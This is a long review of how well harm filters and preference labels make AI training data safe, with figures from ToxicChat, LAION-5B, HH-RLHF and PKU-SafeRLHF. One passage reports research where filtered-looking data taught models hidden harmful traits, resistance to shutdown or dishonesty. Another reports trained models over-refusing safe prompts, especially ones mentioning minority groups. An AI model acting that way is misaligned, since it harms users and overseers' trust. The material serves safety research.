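where m is the miss rate and f is the false-positive rate. A filter with 60% recall and a 2% false-positive rate scores 0.72, whether 7% or 1% of the data is harmful. Yet the share of correct labels is 95% in one case and 98% in the other, and the residual rate falls from 3.0% to 0.41%. Credibility therefore describes the filter, and the residual rate describes the data it leaves.

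A label can also be wrong because a relative judgment is read as an absolute one. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. For its "harmless" part, annotators saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, and the other became the chosen response. Chehbouni and colleagues call a choice between two harmful responses an "Illusion of Choice", and they judged 43.7% of the chosen responses they read to be harmful. The annotators may have made every comparison correctly. The error comes from reading "less harmful" as "harmless", so more accurate annotation would not remove it.

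### Verification bias

Developers often check their filters, but if reviewers look mainly at what the filter flagged, they can miss the unsafe data it let through. In medicine, this is called verification bias, and it occurs when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than patients who test negative. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* lists referral bias, ascertainment bias and work-up bias as other names for it. Leaving out the unexamined patients makes a test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall, look higher than it is.

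*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors scan 500 people for cancer. They recommend a biopsy, which establishes whether a person has cancer, to everyone with an abnormal scan. A few people with normal scans have a biopsy anyway.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
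| People scanned | 100 | 400 |
| People biopsied | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But 5 of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan found cancer. If those 40 people were typical of the 400 with normal scans, the whole group had about 50 cancers. The same reasoning gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

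In data filtering, a flag from the filter corresponds to the abnormal scan, and a person's judgment corresponds to the biopsy. If people judge only flagged examples, they cannot find any of the filter's misses, so its apparent recall is 100%. Precision can still be measured accurately, because it concerns only flagged examples. A developer can therefore report an accurate precision figure without knowing anything about the filter's recall.

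Judging some of the unflagged examples fixes the bias, but when people find few misses, one more or one fewer can change the corrected figure substantially. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and if they had found one, it would have been 87%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when so few misses are found, which is usually the case for filters on mostly harmless data. At a residual rate of 0.76%, a random sample of 500 texts that passed would contain about four harmful ones.

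In ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues tested toxicity detectors only on the prompts that people had annotated, reasoning that the rest would have "little to no effect" on the results. Their trial supports this, but it found only one missed toxic prompt, and finding three would have tripled the estimated rate. Leaving out the other prompts also favours Perspective, because any toxic ones among them had Perspective scores close to zero and would have counted as misses.

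Partial evidence can at least rule out high recall. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, considers a moderation system that has correctly removed T items. If people later confirm C harmful items that it left up, recall is at most T / (T + C). With 63,000 correct removals and 7,000 confirmed misses, it can't exceed 90%, and any unreported misses would only lower the true figure. But T has to include every correct removal, or the ceiling will be too low. An absence of reports doesn't show that nothing was missed, and the paper calls a part of the system with no confirmed misses "unexamined, not clean". The same could be said of a filtered dataset in which nobody has looked for misses.

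### Labels on single examples cannot show a dataset to be safe

Some researchers would not accept that a dataset was safe to train on even if people had judged every example correctly, because what a model learns also depends on how the examples combine, who produced them and which model trains on them.

The best-known argument against treating filtered data as safe comes from Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They found that a student model can acquire its teacher's traits, including harmful ones, from number sequences, computer code or solutions to maths problems, even after filters have removed everything visibly related to the trait. They call this subliminal learning. A model trained on thousands of number lists may therefore change for the worse even if an annotator correctly marked each list as harmless.

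The trait passed reliably from teacher to student only when both started from the same base model or from closely matched ones. This suggests that the filters hadn't just missed subtle hints in the text, since other capable models should have picked those up too. And if the same file can change one model and leave another unchanged, no label on its examples can record that difference.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about why this happens. Suppose a teacher and a student start out identical, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, the student cannot move against the direction of the teacher's step and almost always moves partly along it. The theorem explains why transmission is possible, but it doesn't predict how strong transmission will be over a full training run.

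When they announced *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) said that filtering may not prevent such transmission "even in principle". They recommend tracking where models and data come from, and looking inside trained models as well as at their behaviour.

The safety of a training example also depends on its context. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts behaving harmfully in unrelated conversations. The effect largely disappears if the training prompts ask for the flawed code for teaching purposes. The code is the same in both datasets, so a label based on the code alone could not show which one is dangerous.

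*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows that training data can look ordinary and still cause unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. An automated search produced 6,575 such datasets. Many of them affect models from different families, so using a teacher and student with different base models is not a general protection. Such datasets can also arise without a deliberate search. Ye and colleagues cite business-skills data that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which Anthropic discovered after releasing the model.

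Their results also limit the argument. Machine-learning researchers who read the datasets were barely better than chance at predicting the side effects, but a leading language model was right in 86% of trials. A good enough reader of the dataset could therefore see much of the danger, even if labels on single examples would not have shown it. Because Ye and colleagues searched for surprising datasets, the number they found doesn't show how often ordinary data has such effects. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simpler than real applications and that nobody yet knows which traits can pass between models.

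### Where the views agree

One can believe without contradiction that filtering makes data safer, that someone should measure what it leaves behind, and that even a residual rate of zero would not prove a dataset safe. Many developers already act on more than one of these beliefs. Rao and colleagues relied on GPT-4's labels but had people audit a sample, and Lin and colleagues tested their filter before relying on it.

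The three views probably differ in part because they concern different kinds of data. A harmful passage missed among 600 billion tokens has little influence, and later safety training may offset it. A cluster of misses in a guard model's "safe" class teaches the model to allow similar content. When another model wrote the fine-tuning set, which model wrote it may matter more than anything an annotator could see in the text.

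The views do conflict once someone has to decide what passing a filter proves or how to spend a limited safety budget. Accurate labels reveal overt harm, but money spent on judging examples can't also pay for tests of the trained model. Five questions determine which of these deserves priority:

1. How much harmful text do filters miss? If ToxicChat's trial is typical and misses are spread evenly, treating filtered text as safe is reasonable for many purposes. Finding that filters miss most examples of some particular kind of harm would undermine this, even if their average recall were high.

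2. Does "chosen" mean harmless? It can only do so if at least one of the two responses was harmless. How often that was the case has to be established for each dataset, since the preference label doesn't record it.

3. How much damage do wrong labels do to a trained model? If errors average out, the damage should be small and shrink as the dataset grows. If they cluster, the model should have lasting weaknesses where the filter was weak. Planting the same number of wrong labels at random in one dataset and in a single category of another would help to separate these predictions.

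4. Can data that looks safe teach harmful behaviour? Cloud and colleagues have shown that it can under some conditions. What remains in dispute is how often this happens in ordinary training and whether anyone could foresee it from the data.

5. What does checking cost? Zhu and colleagues estimate that Jigsaw paid roughly two million dollars to have about two million comments judged ten times in each of seven categories, at 1.5 cents per judgement. That is the price of trying to get every label right. Estimating how many are wrong takes only a sample, and at Jigsaw's rate, three yes-or-no judgements on each of 1,000 texts would cost $45. Judging dangerous technical material would cost much more, because it takes experts.

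## How much harmful text filters miss

The share of harmful text that a filter misses can depend heavily on the cut-off score. Lin and colleagues used Perspective API to build ToxicChat, a dataset of chatbot prompts published in 2023. They first set a very low cut-off to decide which prompts people didn't need to read, and the filter missed 2% of harmful text. When they later tested it at its recommended cut-off, it missed 97%.

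### Screening at a very low cut-off

The prompts are first messages that users sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023. Four researchers first labelled the same 720 prompts as a trial, counting a prompt as toxic if at least three of them labelled it toxic. They judged 7.2% toxic, with 96% agreement. They then compared their labels with scores from Perspective and OpenAI's moderation API. Neither tool had a cut-off that cleanly separated toxic prompts from harmless ones, but prompts with very low scores were almost always harmless.

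Lin and colleagues labeled the lowest-scoring prompts "non-toxic" without reading them. To find a cut-off, they divided the scores into bands and calculated how much of the data they could skip if they tolerated a 1% error rate in each band. They could leave 61% unread with Perspective and 40% with OpenAI's tool, so they chose Perspective. The cut-off was 10^−1.43, or about 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first stage of the full collection, 4,668 of 7,599 prompts scored below it, and people read the other 2,931.

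The miss rate in the trial, 1 of 48 toxic prompts or 2.1%, has a 95% confidence interval that runs from 0.05% to 11%. If 7.2% of the 7,599 prompts were toxic, there were about 550 toxic prompts in all. A miss rate of 2.1% would put about 11 of them among the unread prompts, and a miss rate of 11% would put about 60 there. (The published figures don't quite fit together, since 7.2% of 720 is 52 and not 48, but one miss in 52 gives nearly the same interval.)

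Even 60 toxic prompts would be only 1.3% of the 4,668, which is good for imputed labels. The estimate is probably a little optimistic, though, because the researchers used the same 720 prompts to choose the cut-off and to measure what it missed. They also defended the 1% tolerance by comparing it with the annotators' disagreement rate of about 4%. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because annotators can err in either direction, whereas every error in this screening puts a toxic prompt among the "non-toxic" ones.

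After the annotation, the researchers used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts that the annotators had missed. With little extra work, they could also have run GPT-4 on the unread prompts and read whatever it flagged. This would have tested the screening on 4,668 examples instead of the few hundred in the trial.

Leaving the unread prompts out of the detector tests has little effect on recall. The test half of ToxicChat contains roughly 360 toxic prompts. If the unread prompts included another 30 and every detector missed them, recall would fall from 11.7% to 10.8% for OpenAI's tool and from 2.7% to 2.5% for Perspective.

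### The same tools at their usual settings

Those recall figures reflect how developers ordinarily used the tools in 2023. Lin and colleagues applied the 0.7 cut-off recommended on Perspective's website and used the yes-or-no output of OpenAI's tool. They also tested two open classifiers, HateBERT and ToxDectRoberta, and trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on various datasets for comparison. The last column below covers jailbreak prompts.

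| Detector | Precision | Recall | Recall on jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API at 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Perspective has the best precision in the table and the worst recall, so checking only the prompts it flagged would have made it look like a good filter. HateBERT caught most toxic prompts, but its precision was below 7.1%, the share of ToxicChat prompts that are toxic, so its flags were no better than picking prompts at random.

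Suppose a developer had filtered all 10,166 prompts in ToxicChat with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7. About 720 of the prompts are toxic. At 2.7% recall, the filter would remove about 20 of these and leave about 700, lowering the toxic share from 7.1% to 6.9%. OpenAI's tool would lower it to about 6.3%. The developer could describe either filtered set as "non-toxic", although its share of toxic prompts would be close to the original.

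In a dataset labelled this way, the harmful text that the tool misses is labelled safe. If the developer trained a guard model on Perspective's verdicts, about 20 toxic prompts would be labelled "toxic" and 700 "non-toxic". The guard model would learn to treat most toxic prompts as non-toxic, even though about 93% of all the labels were correct. OpenAI's API also supplied the "benign" labels for 944 prompts from real users in WildGuard's training data. If those prompts resembled ToxicChat's and the API was no better by then, about 60 of the labels are wrong.

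At the low cut-off of 0.037, Perspective caught about 98% of toxic prompts, but about 2,400 of the 2,931 prompts it set aside for people to read were harmless. This cut-off is sensible when people review the prompts, but an automatic filter using it would discard about a third of all harmless prompts.

The tools seem to have poor recall mainly because they learned from a different kind of text. People on social media tend to state their views outright, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request may look friendly. The last two rows of the table support this explanation. The same small model caught 19% of toxic prompts after training on Jigsaw's collection of online comments and 69% after training on ToxicChat. Training on six older datasets together raised recall only to 37%. Even after training on ToxicChat, the model still missed 31% of toxic prompts.

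These are 2023 versions, so the figures don't show how today's tools perform. In 2024, WildGuard's developers measured an F1 score of 25.4 for OpenAI's API, which is higher than the 20.6 here but still low. The old figures remain relevant because a conversation that one of these versions passed in 2023 may still be in a training set under the label it got then.

### Language models as labellers

Developers now often use general-purpose language models to filter harmful text. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested seven of them on 1.25 million comments from news sites, or on a sample of about 61,000 of those comments. Several crowd raters had judged each comment. A comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met that threshold. Two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered the same four-option question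 as the raters.

A model that flags more comments will usually catch more toxic ones, so Yue also compared the models when each flagged about as many comments as the crowd did. For this comparison, the Claude models rated each comment from 0 to 100. The table also shows the residual rate each labeller would leave if a developer removed everything it flagged, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Labeller | Comments flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Residual rate |
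|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, raters' question | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, raters' question | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raters' question | 57.0% | 92.2% | 54.1% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, 0–100 rating | 7.5% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, at the crowd's rate | 7.5% | 35.6% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| Detoxify, at the crowd's rate | 7.6% | 54.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
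| Detoxify, usual cut-off of 0.6 | 3.8% | 34.8% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| One human rater | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% | about 3% |

Haiku's 65% recall on news comments is far higher than the 2023 tools' recall on ToxicChat, though news comments are probably an easier test. A developer who used Haiku as a filter would lose more than a fifth of the comments, most of them harmless, and 3.4% of the remaining comments would still be toxic. Qwen reached 92% recall, but only because it flagged more than half of all comments.

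All seven language models had a recall between 27% and 38% when they flagged no more comments than the crowd did. Detoxify, a much smaller classifier from 2020, reached 54%. It had an advantage because it was trained on data labelled for Jigsaw, whose definition of toxicity the raters here also used. Still, a newer and larger model is evidently not always a better filter. A developer needs to know how well its labels match the definition of harm that matters for the dataset.

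Detoxify is also one of the two tools used to assign WildChat's "non-toxic" label. At its usual cut-off, it missed 65% of the toxic news comments. That figure doesn't apply directly to WildChat, which consists of chatbot conversations that a second tool also checked, but it gives no reason to assume that the two tools missed few toxic conversations.

For the last row of the table, Yue picked one rater at random for each comment and compared that rater's verdict with the majority verdict of the others. By that standard, a single person misses 40% of toxic comments. A rater who disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily careless, because many of these comments are borderline. Still, this miss rate means that a labeller with 65% recall isn't necessarily worse than a human reader at finding toxic comments. The human is clearly better at leaving harmless comments unflagged.

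Context affected the ratings even more. A second group of raters read 9,903 replies along with the comments they answered, and called 1.2% of the replies toxic. The original raters, who saw each reply on its own, had called 7.2% toxic. So the great majority of "toxic" replies in this set lose that label in context. A filter's measured recall therefore depends on whose judgement is treated as the truth, and a published figure means little without a description of what the raters were asked and shown.

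### Misses that depend on style, language and type of harm

The overall recall of 65% is more worrying because the misses were not spread evenly. Yue found that the models' labels depended heavily on whether a comment addressed someone as "you". Haiku labeled the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

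To check that the word "you" was responsible, Yue replaced it with third-person words in thousands of comments and had the models label both versions. Haiku's false-positive rate on harmless replies deep in a thread fell from 28% to 20%, and its recall on toxic comments that addressed someone fell by about nine percentage points. Haiku evidently uses direct address as a sign of toxicity in both harmless and toxic comments, so it is probably weaker at recognising hostility towards people outside the conversation.

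A training set filtered by Haiku would therefore contain too little ordinary conversation between people, and the toxic comments left in it would tend to be about someone rather than addressed to them. Neither effect would show up in an overall accuracy figure. Yue found the same excess of flags on Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots. This is reassuring for datasets like WildChat, and it also shows that a bias found in one kind of text may not exist in another.

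Giving Haiku the comment that each reply answered didn't help. Its recall on replies was 72%, but it also flagged 27.5% of the harmless ones. On a second run over about 61,000 comments, 2.4% of its flags changed, so a language model's imputed labels can vary between runs.

Recall also varies with the type of harm. On ToxicChat, Perspective's recall was 2.7% for toxic prompts in general and 1.2% for jailbreak prompts, while the RoBERTa model trained on ToxicChat did better on jailbreak prompts than on the rest, so the gap depends on the training data. Several guard models in Safety-Flag also missed more harm outside their documented categories. A developer who needs to remove dangerous technical advice therefore can't rely on a filter's recall on insults.

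These figures can't be applied to other languages. More than 99% of ToxicChat is in English, and the bias towards "you" concerns pronouns in English comments. A filter trained on less text in a language would plausibly miss more harmful text in it, but developers have to measure how much more for each language they train on.

### Which text the filters remove

Filters for pretraining data are harder to assess because companies disclose little about them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. Reports from around 2020 to 2022 often came with the filtering code or the filtered data, while more recent ones tend to describe filtering in a general sentence or two. The review lists ten reports, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, as not mentioning a strategy for removing harmful content.

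Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on samples of English web pages from August 2024. They had no human labels and so could not measure recall, but they looked at whom the removed text was about. In each sample of roughly 100,000 pages, they found about 128,000 mentions of people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped these by gender and origin. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

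| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for the C4 web dataset | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API at 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
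| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on popular web links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Under every filter aimed at harm, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. The gap is negligible for Perspective, which removed hardly anything, but profanity-check removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men. Some of these removals are what the filters' developers intended. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. Other removals look like mistakes. The phrase "married to" was one of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list, which is supposed to identify hate speech.

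The filters also often flagged different sentences. FastText flagged 2,649 and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check caught only 36% of the sentences FastText flagged. Together they flagged about 3,860 different sentences. If all of those were harmful, recall would be at most 69% for FastText, 56% for profanity-check and 12% for Perspective, which flagged 459. Some flags were certainly wrong, so the real limits may be higher. But two filters that overlap this little can't both catch nearly all harmful text without also flagging a lot of harmless text.

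Quality filters remove far more text, but text flagged by the harm filters made up a larger share of the data after quality filtering than before. The filter that compares pages with Wikipedia kept 85% of all the text but 90.5% of the flagged text. The one based on popular web links kept 55% of all the text and 69% of the flagged text, which increased the flagged share by about a quarter. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that "quality is not a proxy of safety", which agrees with the lack of correlation between quality and safety in the fine-tuning datasets Tulu and SmolTalk.

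### LAION-5B

The best-known failure of filtering involves LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion links to web images with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that they tried to remove illegal images with an automatic filter. They kept other explicit images but scored every image for sexual content so that users could decide what to leave out.

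They expressed two different opinions of these tags. In an appendix, they wrote that anyone could see in their search tool that the tags removed almost all unsafe results, which made them confident that training a generator on the data "will not result in unexpectedly unsafe images". Elsewhere, they called automatic filters far from perfect and advised users not to rely on the tags to create a truly safe subset. The second opinion was better founded, because search results show what a filter removed for a few queries and can't give a miss rate for billions of images.

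The paper reports a test on 5,000 images that people had checked, in which a classifier caught 96.45% of the explicit images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the others. But Schuhmann and colleagues say they moved from this type of classifier to a simpler one. The share of images that a classifier flags must lie between its false-positive rate and its recall, so if the test's rates had held on LAION-5B, at least 7.96% of the dataset would have been flagged. The released tags flag 3%. Either the second classifier behaved differently or ordinary web images differ from the test images, and in both cases the recall of the tags is unknown.

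At this scale, even if the tags had caught 96.45% of explicit images and flagged only explicit images, about 6.5 million explicit images would have passed as safe.

In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it but still described its filters for illegal content as "rigorous" in the announcement (LAION, 2023). On August 30, 2024, it released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and from Thiel's investigation at Stanford. By then, LAION (2024) had concluded that even the best current filters cannot guarantee on their own that such material stays out of a web-scale dataset.

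This case doesn't provide a miss rate for the sexual-content tags, because the original release deliberately included images that the tags had marked as unsafe. The separate filter for illegal images failed, letting through the 2,236 links. They make up 0.000038% of the dataset, or about one in 2.6 million, so a random sample of a million images would probably have contained none of them. Such a rate would be of little concern for mild insults in pretraining text, but for this material it was enough to justify withdrawing the whole dataset.

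LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by the time it checked. But the bound applies only to material that the organisations had already identified, so it doesn't count any unreported images that the filter missed.

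## Whether the chosen response in a preference pair is harmless

The chosen response in a preference pair is often harmful, because annotators frequently have to choose between two harmful responses. Estimates of how often this happens range from 6.6% to 82.2% of pairs. Much of that spread arises because researchers examined different pairs and defined harm differently.

### From "less harmful" to "harmless"

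Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get back at a neighbour whose dog barks all night. One response suggests playing loud music against his wall at three in the morning, and the other suggests letting the air out of his tyres. An annotator who has to name the more harmful response picks the one about the tyres. The dataset then labels the music response "chosen" and the tyre response "rejected", without recording that both recommend harassing the neighbour.

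A developer who uses the chosen response on its own turns the relative judgement into an absolute one. Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen responses before applying DPO, and here that step would teach the model to suggest the music. A developer could also split each pair to train a guard model, labelling the chosen response "harmless" and the rejected one "harmful". *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav) also treats the judgement as absolute when it sets out the DPO formula. It defines the chosen response as safe and the rejected one as unsafe, although it reports that most pairs in both of its sources don't fit that description.

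The mathematics of preference training doesn't supply the missing information. Reward models usually learn from pairs through a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The Bradley–Terry model calculates the probability that one response is preferred over another from the difference between their scores. Scores of 5 and 3 give a probability of 88%, and so do scores of −5 and −7. Preference pairs alone therefore can't establish the score above which a response is harmless. DPO has the same limitation.

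Choosing the better of two responses helps least when the model that wrote them fails consistently on the same prompts. If each response to a prompt is independently harmful with probability q, both are harmful with probability q², and then even a perfect annotator has to choose a harmful one. A model that gives harmful responses half the time on every prompt would produce a harmful chosen response in 25% of pairs. But a model that always gives harmful responses to half the prompts, and never to the rest, would produce one in 50% of pairs.

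### The audit of HH-RLHF

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) has two parts. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless part, they tried to get the model to say something harmful and picked the more harmful response. Anthropic didn't define harm for them because it wanted varied prompts. Some crowdworkers asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup.

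Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations from the harmless part to develop a set of categories. They then drew a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 chosen conversations and sorted these 4,200 by hand:

| Category | What the model did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Wrote nonsense, repeated the question, failed to understand it or asked for more information | 44.5% |
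| Harmful | Answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups | 43.7% |

By this count, 56.3% of the chosen responses were harmless, but about four in five of those were harmless only because the model had failed to answer. A developer who fine-tunes on the chosen responses would therefore be training on many harmful answers, an even larger number of useless ones, and few good refusals.

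If the crowdworkers always avoided the harmful response when they could, both responses were harmful in 43.7% of pairs. The model must then have given harmful responses between 43.7% and 66% of the time. The rate is 43.7% if it always failed on certain prompts and never on the rest, and 66% if it was equally likely to fail on every prompt.

With 4,200 conversations, the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points either way. The judgements are a larger source of uncertainty, because members of the research team did all the reading and judged each conversation once. They also trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on the whole harmless part, which gave a similar distribution. This is weak support, because the classifier will tend to reproduce any bias in the labels.

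Preferred responses are harmful in other datasets too, at different rates. In BeaverTails, a safety dataset from the group that made PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators ranked the responses and also labelled each one safe or unsafe. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, 45% of the preferred responses were harmful by those labels. In a benchmark with 58 harmlessness examples, they judged 12% of the preferred responses harmful.

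### What models learned from HH-RLHF

To see what models learn from the dataset, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, three older models with little or no safety training. They trained one version of each on the helpful part only, one on the whole dataset, and one on the whole dataset minus every prompt that contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They fine-tuned each version on the chosen responses and then applied DPO.

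The models were tested on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which resemble unsafe requests. Each cell below gives the refusal rate on safe prompts, followed by the rate on unsafe prompts.

| Model | Helpful part only | Whole dataset | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
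| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Adding the harmless part made every model refuse far more unsafe prompts. It also reduced toxic language. When GPT-2 generated 25 continuations each for toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the chance that at least one was toxic fell from 54% to 16%. A dataset in which nearly half of the "harmless" chosen responses are harmful can therefore still make a model safer. This makes sense because a comparison between two harmful responses still indicates which is worse.

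But some of the apparent gain comes from models failing to answer. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a model that apologised for not understanding a question counted as refusing it. GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its responses after training on the whole dataset, and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the whole dataset apologised and asked the user to rephrase. It had evidently learned this from the "unhelpful" responses that annotators chose because the alternatives were worse.

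The unnecessary refusals also affected some groups more than others. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts about discrimination from XSTest to make 1,250 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the whole dataset refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". This broadly matches the training data, where terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part, in which users are trying to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part.

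Removing prompts with identity terms lowered GPT-2's refusal rate for safe prompts about almost every group, which supports the idea that the model had linked the terms themselves to harm. But it also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe prompts, so it isn't a complete remedy, and the researchers didn't intend it as one.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of the harmful chosen responses, because the researchers didn't train a model with only those pairs removed. The refusals might have been equally uneven if every chosen response had been a polite refusal, since the identity terms would still have appeared mostly in provocative prompts. Experiments that flip labels on purpose can separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of the prompts.

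### PKU-SafeRLHF and the cleaned pairs

PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and each response also has a label marking it as safe or unsafe. A later version adds 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. But DPO needs only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, so a developer can convert the dataset to that format and drop the safety labels without causing an error.

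The "winning" response in a preference pair can be the more harmful one. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which presents the dataset, uses "winning" for the more helpful response in helpfulness comparisons but for the more harmful response in harmlessness comparisons. The harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. A developer who assumed that the winner was always the better response would train a model to prefer more harmful responses.

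Kumar, Smith and Yadav tested whether the "chosen" label indicates a safe response in both datasets. They had the language model GPT-4o-mini classify every response as safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. They kept a pair only if the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. The last three rows of the table were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

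| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs classified | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs, or 11.8%, met the condition. Kumar, Smith and Yadav released these as a new dataset, PiKacHHU.

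One paper describes the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted", but its figures don't support this. A pair is inverted if the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, which the paper's own judge found in about 0.3% of pairs. In nearly all the other pairs with an unsafe chosen response, both responses are unsafe. An inverted pair teaches a model to prefer the worse response, whereas a pair of unsafe responses may still teach it which is worse. A pair of unsafe responses becomes dangerous mainly when a developer treats the chosen one as a good example.

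The 82.2% figure needs some caution. If 82.2% of chosen responses and 97.9% of rejected ones are unsafe, then 90% of all the responses are unsafe. But Zhu and colleagues, who used the safety labels on single responses in an earlier release, describe safe and unsafe responses as fairly evenly balanced. Either the 43,452 pairs are a more harmful selection or GPT-4o-mini was stricter than the dataset's annotators. Comparing its labels with the dataset's own safety labels for the same responses would show which explanation is right.

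Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o-mini errs towards leniency. Two of the researchers labelled 200 responses, half of which it had called safe and half unsafe, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had called a response safe that they considered unsafe. The responses came from tests of the trained models and their starting versions, not from the preference data, so its error rate on the preference data may differ.

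PiKacHHU's labels are therefore imputed too, since each chosen response counts as safe because GPT-4o-mini classified it that way. If 13% of those classifications were wrong, as in the check, about 1,400 of the 10,931 chosen responses would be unsafe. That rate would still be far below the 82.2% in the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, but a user who needed clean examples of refusals would have to check the responses again.

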